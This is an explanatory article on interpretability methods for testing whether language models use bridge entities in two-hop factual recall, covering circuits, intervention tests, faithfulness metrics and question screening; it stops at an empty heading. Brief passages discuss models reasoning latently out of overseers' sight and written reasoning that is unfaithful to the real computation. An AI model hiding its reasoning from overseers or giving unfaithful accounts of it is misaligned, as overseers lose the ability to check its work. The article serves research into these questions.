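# Testing whether a language model's internal steps in multi-hop factual recall are faithful, using circuit analysis

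## Two-hop questions and the parts of the model that answer them

Answering a two-hop question requires chaining two facts. For example, to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person first works out that Dallas is in Texas, then recalls that the capital of Texas is Austin. A large language model can complete the sentence with "Austin" without writing "Texas". It may have computed "Texas" internally or reached "Austin" by some other route, and the output looks the same either way.

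Telling these apart is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it using this sentence and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found signs of a real two-step computation running alongside a shortcut. To follow their evidence, readers need some notation and a rough picture of how the model works.

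### Notation

Researchers write a fact as a triplet (e, r, e′) of subject, relation and object, such as (Texas, capital, Austin). A two-hop question chains two facts, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3), where the object of the first is the subject of the second. The question includes e1, r1 and r2 but not e2, which is called the bridge entity, and the answer is e3.

| Symbol | Role | Dallas question | A second example |
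|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | source entity | Dallas | "Superstition" (the song) |
| r1 | first relation | state containing | singer |
| e2 | bridge entity | Texas | Stevie Wonder |
| r2 | second relation | capital | mother |
| e3 | target entity, the answer | Austin | Lula |

The second example comes from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*. They treat each relation as a function, so that e2 = r1(e1) and the answer is r2(r1(e1)). This works only where a relation has a single object, or one far better known than the rest. They also pair every two-hop prompt with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity. For the Dallas example, the one-hop prompt would be "The capital of Texas is". Both prompts have the same correct completion, but the two-hop prompt leaves the model to identify Texas itself.

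### Why the answer does not reveal the route

Dallas and Austin are large cities in the same state, and many texts mention both. A model could learn a direct association between them during training and answer without using Texas as an intermediate step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues identify this as one reason a correct answer may not be evidence of two-hop reasoning. Another is that a model may guess a frequent answer, such as "United States" when a question asks for a country, and often be right. A model might also treat "capital of the state containing" as a single relation and go from city to capital in one lookup.

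These routes are not mutually exclusive. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a model's prediction to combine several pathways, from shallow matching of words that tend to occur together to proper multi-hop reasoning. An answer may therefore come from both reasoning and recall, in proportions that vary by question.

The difference matters when editing a model's facts. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer edited that one fact in the model. If the model answers the Dallas question by way of Texas, its answer should change too. If it stores the link from Dallas to Austin separately, the old answer will remain after the edit, as will the answers for every other Texan city. Yang and colleagues conclude that editing base facts can never be enough for a model that recalls complex facts instead of inferring them.

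Researchers study these latent steps, which a model computes before it writes its answer, separately from the reasoning it writes out. When a model first writes "Dallas is in Texas" (a practice known as chain-of-thought), its overseers can read that step, and the model can use the word "Texas" as input for the next one. When it answers immediately, every step has to happen in its activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to the output. Much of the hope for overseeing AI systems rests on reading their written reasoning. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* argues that this hope depends on whether models need to write their reasoning down or can do the same work in their activations. Two-hop questions are about the simplest way to study this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that if models could not chain even two facts without writing, many complex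 tasks would presumably require written reasoning as well.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the 2020 model GPT-3. Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer.

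Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the way of looking at this that most later work adopts. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Attention and MLP layers read from it and add their results back in, so at any depth

residual stream = token embedding + sum of all attention and MLP outputs so far.

Because each layer only adds to a running total, layer 20 can still use what layer 5 added, unless a layer in between cancels it. It also means researchers can remove one component's contribution, or replace it with another, and see what happens to the answer. Most tests of two-hop reasoning depend on these interventions.

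Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel, and a head does two separable things. It assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, which determine where it reads. It also applies a fixed linear map to whatever it finds there, which determines what it copies. Written out, with A(i, j) for the weight that position i places on position j, x(j) for the residual stream at j and W for the copying map:

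head output at i = W · Σⱼ A(i, j) x(j).

At the final word of the Dallas prompt, one head might place most of its attention weight on the "Dallas" position and copy only information about the state, not about the city's sports teams. The graphs of Lindsey and colleagues trace what the heads copy but take the attention weights A as given, so they cannot explain why a head attends to a particular position.

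MLP layers process each position's vector separately, so they move no information between positions. They project the vector onto a larger set of units called neurons, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, and project the result back to the residual stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The model answers "Austin" when the token "Austin" has the highest logit.

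In most language models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. At the token "Dallas", the model has already processed "the capital of the state containing", so it has the information it needs to identify Texas at that position. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) therefore singles out two positions in a two-hop prompt: the last token of the source entity ("Dallas") and the last token of the whole prompt ("is"), where the model has to produce the answer.

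### Superposition, features and circuits

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so there is rarely one that is active exactly when Texas is relevant. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. One network had only two dimensions in which to store five input properties of differing importance. When all the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, activating one direction looks like slightly activating its neighbours. But properties that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and a nonlinear function can filter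 out small amounts of noise. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so a large model could store far more concepts this way than it has neurons.

It is less certain whether large models do so. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

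Researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that are active on few inputs and often match a concept people can name. If a direction represents Texas, the feature's strength on a given prompt is roughly the projection of the activations onto that direction, and adding or subtracting the direction should make Texas-related output more or less likely. However, Barez and colleagues list representations that a single direction describes badly, and they warn that finding a direction that steers a concept does not show that the model represents the concept only there.

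A circuit is a part of the model's computation that accounts for some behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph whose nodes are components (attention heads, MLP layers) or features, and whose edges are the flows of information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a whole skill across a dataset, while others trace how features interact on one prompt. In a circuit for the Dallas question, latent two-hop reasoning would appear as a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut as a path that skips Texas.

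### How a model recalls a single fact

Two-hop reasoning presumably builds on whatever a model does to recall one fact, and there is a standard account of that simpler process. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) developed it by studying two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. One of its prompts was "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". First, early MLP layers add a wide range of facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. For example, translating GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" into vocabulary words gave "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads there use that information to fetch the matching attribute from the subject's position.

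The evidence came from blocking attention between token positions. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words lowered that probability by 35–45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, which is consistent with the last position taking in those words before the subject. Geva and colleagues observed attention fetching the answer in about 70% of predictions, so this mechanism did not account for every prediction even in these models.

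Later work has complicated the account. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models but found that early attention layers contribute more in Qwen models. One of their tests did not show this until they disabled the attention layers more forcefully. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that had to process an entity before the model could answer. They fed the layers outside the set activations from a prompt about a different entity, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel in a question about her mother tongue. For most facts, the set contained several non-adjacent layers, and at least one other set, usually deeper,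 could do the same job. Because of such backups, a model may still answer correctly after a test disables the layers it normally uses, so a correct answer does not show that those layers were unused.

Even in its simple form, the account shows why the second hop is hard. For "The capital of Texas is", the model can load facts about Texas at the token "Texas" and fetch the capital from there. The Dallas prompt doesn't contain the token "Texas", so Texas can appear only as one of the many facts loaded at "Dallas". The model then has to use that fact as the subject of a new lookup, with only the remaining layers available.

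### How the question arose

This line of research began in 2022, when Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often missed two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge even when they could answer both halves. This became known as the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of examples where a model gets both single hops right and their composition wrong. In *Memory Injections* (2023), Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-2. The model could name the Great Barrier Reef as the largest coral reef and could say off which coast the Great Barrier Reef lies, but it had trouble saying off which coast "the largest coral reef system in the world" lies. Adding a representation of the reef's name to the model's activations raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%, which suggested that the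 model had been missing the bridge entity, in this case the reef. Probing studies in 2024 tried to read the bridge entity out of the activations of larger models. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues did this for 45,595 two-hop prompts and found substantial evidence for the first hop but weaker evidence for the second, while Biran and colleagues examined where in the network each hop takes place. In March 2025, the feature graphs of Lindsey and colleagues let researchers follow a chain of named intermediate steps on a single prompt.

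Small models, at least, still often fail to combine facts they know. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports on three models of one to two billion parameters that knew nearly all the individual facts in 20 two-hop chains but completed only 11 or 12 of the chains. When they failed, they typically answered with the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, as if they had stopped after the first hop. Larger models do better on harder material. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested a range of models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" without letting them write out any reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Anthropic's Opus 4 answered 31%.

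## Deciding what would count as a faithful step

Before testing whether "Texas" was a real step on the way to "Austin", a researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question. This requires first specifying what "faithful" means, because people in this field use the word in four ways.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

In two-hop recall, an internal step is faithful if the model uses that step to compute its answer. Texas is a faithful step in the Dallas question if the model works out Texas and then uses it to get Austin.

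A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual test, which is to run the model on a normal prompt, replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a prompt that calls for a different answer, and check whether the model still gives the original answer. A circuit can pass this test without containing any intermediate step. Suppose a model has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The few components that read "Dallas" and write "Austin" would form a faithful circuit that doesn't involve Texas.

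The term "faithful" also applies to substitute models, which researchers sometimes build by replacing parts of a model with more interpretable units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) correct their substitute on each prompt so that its outputs match the original's exactly, but they point out that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. So they measure "mechanistic faithfulness" by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing the responses. If the original uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, but the substitute gets from Dallas to Austin directly, then Texas is a faithful step in the original and the substitute is unfaithful.

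Finally, written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes such text as looking convincingly like a paper trail of thought, and quotes the view that a lot of it can be taken out. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) mentions a causal test: making the model unlearn the information behind a written step to see whether it was using that information. If a model recalls Austin directly but writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", its written reasoning is true but unfaithful. A model that answers "Austin" at once by way of Texas has a faithful internal step but no written reasoning to judge.

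### Rival accounts of a correct answer

There are at least four explanations of how a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

The first is serial composition, in which one group of layers finds Texas and a later group uses it to look up Austin. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis in *Layer-Order Inversion*.

Alternatively, the model may have memorised a link from subject to answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes research that traced failures of knowledge editing to "shortcut neurons", which link the first and last entities directly.

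The model might also add two constraints in parallel. The mention of Dallas raises the scores of everything Texan, including Houston, Austin and the Alamo, while the wording of the question raises the scores of all capitals. Austin gets both boosts and scores highest, although the model never looked up the capital of Texas. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found this kind of addition in the recall of single facts, where several contributions, each insufficient alone, sum to the correct answer. The same may happen in two-hop questions.

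The last possibility is a mixture, either because the model handles different questions differently or because several routes contribute to the same answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* has evidence of variation between questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick prompted Llama 3 (3B) with example input-output pairs and looked only at cases where the model got each hop right on its own. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to earlier activations to show which words those activations make most likely. When the model turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite appeared in these readings in nearly every example. When it turned a film title into the director's birth year, the director almost never appeared, even where the answer was right. Across all tasks, the intermediate was either prominent or practically absent in 82% of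 examples.

Their prompts mostly left the relations unstated ("Q: film title, A: year") to avoid nudging the model towards working in steps. A prompt that spells out "the capital of the state containing" may well produce more step-by-step processing. Whether the model worked in steps was also only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22 across tasks), so a model's success on a kind of question is a poor guide to how it reaches the answer.

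The accounts make different predictions about interventions:

| Account | Remove Texas | Replace Texas with California | Change Dallas to Oakland but keep Texas in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial composition | Austin loses most of its lead | Sacramento | Austin |
| Memorised link | No effect | Austin | Sacramento |
| Parallel constraints | Austin loses its lead over other capitals | Sacramento | Austin |
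| Mixture on one prompt | Austin loses part of its lead | Depends on the balance of routes | Depends on the balance of routes |

A successful swap from Texas to California therefore counts against a purely memorised link, but serial composition and parallel constraints both predict it. Varying the timing of the swap and freezing components can help distinguish these two. Under serial composition, the model uses the state to look up the capital, so swapping the state after the lookup should do nothing, and freezing the components that perform the lookup should block the effect of an earlier swap. Under parallel constraints, the Texan component adds directly to the scores of Texan words, so there is no lookup to freeze, and swapping the state should work about as late as swapping the answer itself.

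### Criteria in order of strength

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that the activations contain some information about the feature, and the highest is that an account built from features predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. They warn that evidence for one level doesn't automatically carry over to another. Something similar holds for claims about a bridge entity, and there are also roughly six things to ask for.

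The least demanding standard is that the model represents the bridge at all, meaning that a researcher can read Texas out of its activations. This is weak evidence of a faithful step, because a model that retrieves facts about a subject as soon as it processes the name probably represents Texas whenever "Dallas" appears, whatever the question. Tigges and colleagues make the same criticism of probes, small classifiers trained to read information from activations, because probes can detect features that the model doesn't use.

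Failing to find Texas with a linear probe also doesn't prove that it is absent, because the model may store it in a form that a linear probe reads poorly. Shi, Li and colleagues give an example with two rarely active features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. No linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, while a simple nonlinear one explains nearly all of it.

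It's better evidence if removing the bridge harms the answer. But deleting a large component of the activations might disrupt almost any answer, for reasons unrelated to geography. A lack of damage is also ambiguous, because the backup layers that Hochman and colleagues found could compensate for the removal.

Replacing the bridge is more informative, because the serial account then predicts one particular wrong answer. If California replaces Texas and the model answers "Sacramento", general disruption is an unlikely explanation. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tried this on vision-language models. In one case, the model was given an image of the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After an intervention on the components related to the country, with the flag and the question unchanged, it answered "Athens,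 Attica". In a set of 40 such cases, changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital as well gave better control. The second result suggests that the country components didn't carry all the relevant information, although the first replacement may also have been incomplete.

The same study included a control that replaced the model's entire internal state, and the model then gave the target answer every time. We would expect this whether or not the model reasons in steps, because the transplanted state contains the new answer as well as the new country. A replacement is therefore informative only to the extent that it is narrow, changing the country without also supplying the answer.

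A faithful step must also act before the answer it supposedly leads to. Liu and colleagues checked the order in which entities appear in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions of two, three and four hops. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation from one prompt into another and reads what the model writes. On two-hop questions, the order was as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge became readable at the subject around layer 5 on average, and the answer became readable at the last token around layer 10. But on four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject.

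Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against strict hop-by-hop processing. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that deeper attention layers select among them. This is a reasonable reading, but the first layer where a method can read an entity isn't necessarily the layer where the model uses it. An early trace of the answer could be a vague association that a later lookup confirms. A better way to establish timing is to replace the bridge entity at each layer and see at what depth this no longer changes the answer.

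A good intervention should also leave unrelated things alone. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a swap designed to do this. Its Jacobian lens assigns every word in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. To swap two words, the researchers measure how strongly the activation points along each word's direction, exchange the two values, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model still writes fluent English and only the geography changes, general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result.

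It also helps to check whether the swap correctly changes the answers to other questions. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in this part of Claude's activations, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. Replacing France with another country should therefore change all three answers to match the new country. A swap that worked only for capitals would look more like a direct edit of the answer than a change to the intermediate step.

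Another control is a replacement that should make no difference. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how models of three to four billion parameters learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints. Replacing one example with a sentence of the opposite kind moved the model's preference between the labels by 2.87 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability, and 2 nats is a factor of about seven). Replacing it with a different sentence of the same kind moved the preference by only 0.08 nats. The equivalent for the Dallas question would be to insert the Texas representation from a prompt about Houston and check that the model still outputs "Austin".

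### The mediated share

The most demanding criterion asks how much of the effect passes through the bridge. Changing Dallas to Oakland changes everything about the prompt's subject, including its state. Changing only the bridge leaves the subject as Dallas and tells the model, in effect, that Dallas is in California. Comparing the two gives the mediated share:

mediated share = (effect of changing only the bridge) / (effect of changing the subject).

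In this invented example, the gap is the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento", so a positive gap favours Austin. The gap is +6 with Dallas in the prompt and −4 with Oakland, so changing the subject moves it by 10. With Dallas still in the prompt and only the bridge changed to California, the gap is −1. That is a movement of 7, so the mediated share is 7/10.

It's tempting to conclude that a shortcut accounts for the other 3/10. That would be right if the routes simply added up, but they may not. To measure the rest of the model separately, a researcher can put Oakland in the prompt while keeping the bridge at Texas. The result could be any of these:

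| Gap with Oakland in the prompt and Texas as the bridge | Share through everything except the bridge | Total with the bridge's 7/10 |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1/10 | 80% |
| +3 | 3/10 | 100% |
| +1 | 5/10 | 120% |

In the top row, the routes partly compensate for each other. Losing the other information about Dallas lowers the score by only 1 point when Texas is in place, but by 3 points (from −1 to −4) when the bridge is California. In the bottom row, the routes work best together, so disrupting either one does disproportionate damage, and both measurements include some of the same damage.

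Statisticians know this problem from mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *MediEncoder* (2026) describes the total effect as the sum of a "natural indirect effect" through the intermediate and a "natural direct effect" that bypasses it, each measured from a different baseline. In the Dallas example, we first change the bridge (from +6 to −1), then change the rest with the new bridge in place (from −1 to −4). The effects add up to 7 + 3 = 10, whichever row of the table is true. Two shares measured from the same baseline, with Dallas and Texas both intact, need not add up to 100%.

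*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used natural indirect effects to look for the components that supply the bridge in two-hop geography puzzles. Gao and Gao cut connections to measure more directly how much of an effect passes through particular components. They found that 60% of the effect of switching a sentence's class passed through a set of attention heads they had identified as reading the labels. They also held components at their original values while changing something earlier in the network. If holding a component makes the effect disappear, the effect was passing through that component.

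A share can also exceed 100% or be negative, because some components suppress the answer. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that suppress the most recent label, and removing them nearly tripled the model's margin in favour of the correct label. If part of a model suppresses Austin whenever Dallas appears, changing the bridge alone could have a larger effect than changing the city.

The accuracy of the share depends on the intervention. If the direction labelled "Texas" also contains some of "Austin", the swap directly changes part of the answer too, and the share comes out too high. If Texas is spread over several directions and the researcher changes only one of them, the share will usually come out too low.

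### How researchers judge circuits

Researchers who propose a circuit for a whole task face similar questions. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, list three properties of an ideal circuit. It should perform as well as the full model (mechanism preservation), removing it should eliminate the model's ability to do the task (mechanism localisation), and it should contain no redundant connections (minimality). They turn each property into a statistical test. To test minimality, for example, they add random paths to a circuit and check whether its own connections matter more than the random ones.

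Researchers applied the three tests to six published circuits. The two that programmers had written into tiny models by hand passed all three. Of the four found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed only minimality, and two passed none, though all four were still much better than random parts of the model. Since these well-known circuits for simple tasks fall short of the ideal, a circuit for two-hop recall probably will too.

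Many papers also report completeness, which measures what survives without the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines both scores on the same scale. Write m for a measure of performance, such as the Austin–Sacramento gap, and let "nothing" stand for a model in which the researcher has overwritten every component:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

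completeness = [m(everything but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. (The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different quantity.) Suppose the gap is 6 in the full model, 0 with everything overwritten, 5.4 with the circuit alone and 3 with the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then 0.9, which is close to perfect, but completeness is 0.5 because half of the preference for Austin remains without the circuit.

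Real circuits also show signs of redundancy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for small sets of neurons behind 16 predictions in a model built to be easy to interpret. A median of 12 neurons was enough to recover at least 95% of the target probability, but for some prompts, removing the neurons left much of that probability intact. Tigges and colleagues note that nobody has a definitive way to verify that a circuit is complete.

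Comparisons with random circuits are useful because any large enough part of a model might score well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored higher than all of its random sets. This rules out luck, but it doesn't show that a circuit passes through any particular intermediate. Circuit scores show which components matter, but a researcher still has to find out whether those components represent Texas.

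All these scores depend on what replaces the parts a researcher removes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this on the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original researchers reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied the method in ways that all seemed reasonable. They overwrote connections instead of whole components, used activations from a single other prompt instead of an average, or overwrote every token position instead of selected ones. Depending on the combination of choices, the circuit scored above 100% or below zero.

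The order of averaging also affected the score. The original score averaged the preferences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher numbers, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The mediated share has the same weakness, because if changing Dallas to Oakland barely moves the gap on some prompt, the denominator is close to zero and the share can be enormous.

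Some of this is more than noise, because different ways of removing a component test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny hand-built model that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information and breaks the model, which suggests that the connection belongs in the circuit, but substituting its value from another input of the same length changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't. Both results are correct, and choosing between them depends on whether tracking position is part of the task.

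"Removing Texas" is ambiguous in the same way. Setting the Texas representation to zero may also erase the fact that the question is about a US state. Replacing it with an average over prompts about many states keeps that fact and erases only which state it is. Inserting the activation from an Oakland prompt supplies a wrong state. Averaging is probably the fairest test of whether the model needs the information that the state is Texas. Results from zeroing are hard to interpret, whether or not the answer changes. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness scores varied more under zeroing than under averaging, and that a set of attention heads could score well when kept alone even though removing it did comparatively little harm.

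### When a shortcut also contributes

Now suppose that changing the bridge to California moves the gap from +6 to +1 instead of −1. The mediated share is then 5/10, and the model still answers "Austin". Whether Texas counts as a faithful step here depends on what we want to use the word "faithful" for.

Under a permissive definition, the Texas step counts as faithful. Texas accounts for half of the effect of changing the city, so the model computes its answer partly by way of Texas, even though it also uses a second route. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier argument that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any interpretation is an approximation. A permissive definition is also more practical, because if models recall even single facts by adding up several contributions, almost no step in a large model will be the only route to an answer, and almost none would meet a definition that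 requires exclusivity. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found both a route through Texas and a direct one.

By a strict standard, the step is not faithful, because the model would have said "Austin" without it. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first hop. In such cases, the model may compute the bridge and even use it a little, but an engineer who edits the bridge won't change the answer, and an overseer who sees "Texas" in the activations will overestimate how much the answer depends on it. Someone who holds this standard will require the answer to change when the bridge is edited, or will leave out questions where a direct link is likely, as Yang and colleagues did.

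The permissive answer seems better as a definition, because it describes what the model did, while the strict one also depends on how strong the alternatives were. But the strict answer captures what matters for editing and oversight. Researchers can cover both by reporting the mediated share and whether the answer changed. A share of 5/10 with "Austin" still on top means the model uses Texas but doesn't depend on it. With a share of 7/10 and a gap of −1, the model uses Texas and would have given a different answer without it, though a shortcut may also have contributed.

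## Choosing questions that can separate reasoning from recall

A poorly chosen question can't show whether a model chains facts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that can chain facts may still fail because it doesn't know which state Dallas is in. A model that has read "Dallas" and "Austin" together thousands of times could answer correctly from that association alone. Researchers therefore screen their questions before examining the model's internals, using its outputs and, when available, its training text.

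### Does the model know both facts?

A test can start by prompting the model for each fact separately, with prompts such as "Dallas is in the state of" and "The capital of Texas is". Biran and colleagues repeated this screening for every model they studied, since models differ in which facts they can recall. They sorted the remaining questions into two groups, those where the model got the first hop and the whole question right, and those where it got each hop right but the whole question wrong. A test of faithfulness needs questions from the first group, because there has to be a correct answer to explain. But that group contains only questions the model answered correctly, so its share of faithful steps may differ from the share across all the questions a model might be given.

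Many questions drop out at this stage even when the model can recall each fact separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the friend was one of 100,000 people. In most of the experiments, models rarely answered correctly about people in the held-out part of the data, even when they could recall both the friend's name and the friend's birthday. With small models, there may be almost no questions left to study. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), latent two-hop answering began to appear only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Even there, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared with 500 tokens of background text.

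Asking the two-hop question in several wordings also helps, since a model may complete one sentence correctly only because it resembles a sentence from training. Word order also affects what the model can compute at each word. In "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", "Dallas" comes before "capital", so the model's computation at "Dallas" can't yet reflect that the question is about capitals. A question that the model answers correctly whichever of the two words comes first is a safer choice.

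The rest of the prompt can affect accuracy as much as the question's wording. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question as filler, which raised Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%. If a researcher screens questions in one format and intervenes in another, the model may no longer answer them correctly.

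### Can the model guess the answer?

Biran and colleagues tested for guessing by leaving out part of each question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", one prompt omits the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and another omits the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If the model answers "Yoko Ono" to either prompt, the question is a poor test of two-hop reasoning.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, used prompts without the first relation to study models they had fine-tuned on single facts. They asked in which city a novel "was born", without mentioning its author. Where fine-tuning had taught a model to answer the full two-hop question, it had also made the right city more likely on the shortened prompt. They take this as evidence of a direct link from subject to answer. But because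 a novel can't be born and the person most readily associated with it is its author, the model may have filled in the missing relation and reached the city through the author. This check will therefore throw out some good questions along with the bad ones, which is acceptable when there are thousands to choose from.

Some answers are easy to guess from the relations alone, so Greenblatt aimed for question types where always giving the most likely answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. He applied the same limit to guessing the bridge. He also tried to avoid descriptions that are practically another name for the bridge. Andrew Johnson is so often described as "the 17th US president" that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

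Another way to catch guesses is to change the subject to one with a different bridge. When *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) did this, the model still gave the original answer on 7.9% of the questions. However, this check doesn't detect the most worrying shortcut, a direct link from subject to answer. If a model has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing Dallas to Oakland removes the cue, so the model will stop answering Austin and pass.

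### Preparing a partner question

The question with the changed subject can also be used in later swaps. To replace Texas with California inside the model, a researcher needs a prompt that makes the model represent California, such as the same sentence with Oakland as the subject. Houston would not work because its bridge is also Texas.

Yang and colleagues made pairs of this kind by replacing "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", chosen at random from the same type of question. For a swap experiment, the model also has to answer both questions correctly, and the two answers should begin with different tokens so that their scores are easy to compare. It helps if the two subjects have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

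### Do the subject and answer appear together in training text?

A memorised link is most likely where the subject and answer often occur in the same texts, so the most direct way to avoid one is to search the training data for such pairs and drop the questions that use them. But companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to search public web text and assume that the model saw something similar. A search for "Dallas" near "Austin" will also miss texts that are in other languages or use another name for the city.

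Greenblatt avoided the search by choosing relations that make a link unlikely. One example is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The question is valid, but few texts would mention rubidium together with the winner of the 1937 prize.

Researchers can also invent the facts. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* describes an experiment with 693 chains of facts about fictional characters. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. After fine-tuning, the models knew the individual facts, but when they had learned the two facts in separate documents, they chained them no better than chance. They did better when only one fact was invented. A model trained on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python" could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent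 reasoning* therefore warns against spurious failures as well as spurious successes, since models may handle newly taught facts differently from those they learned in their original training. Questions that combine one invented fact with one real one look like the best compromise for anyone able to fine-tune the model, because no training text links Kevin to Python's creator, but the model learned who created Python during its original training.

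### TwoHopFact and the filtered datasets

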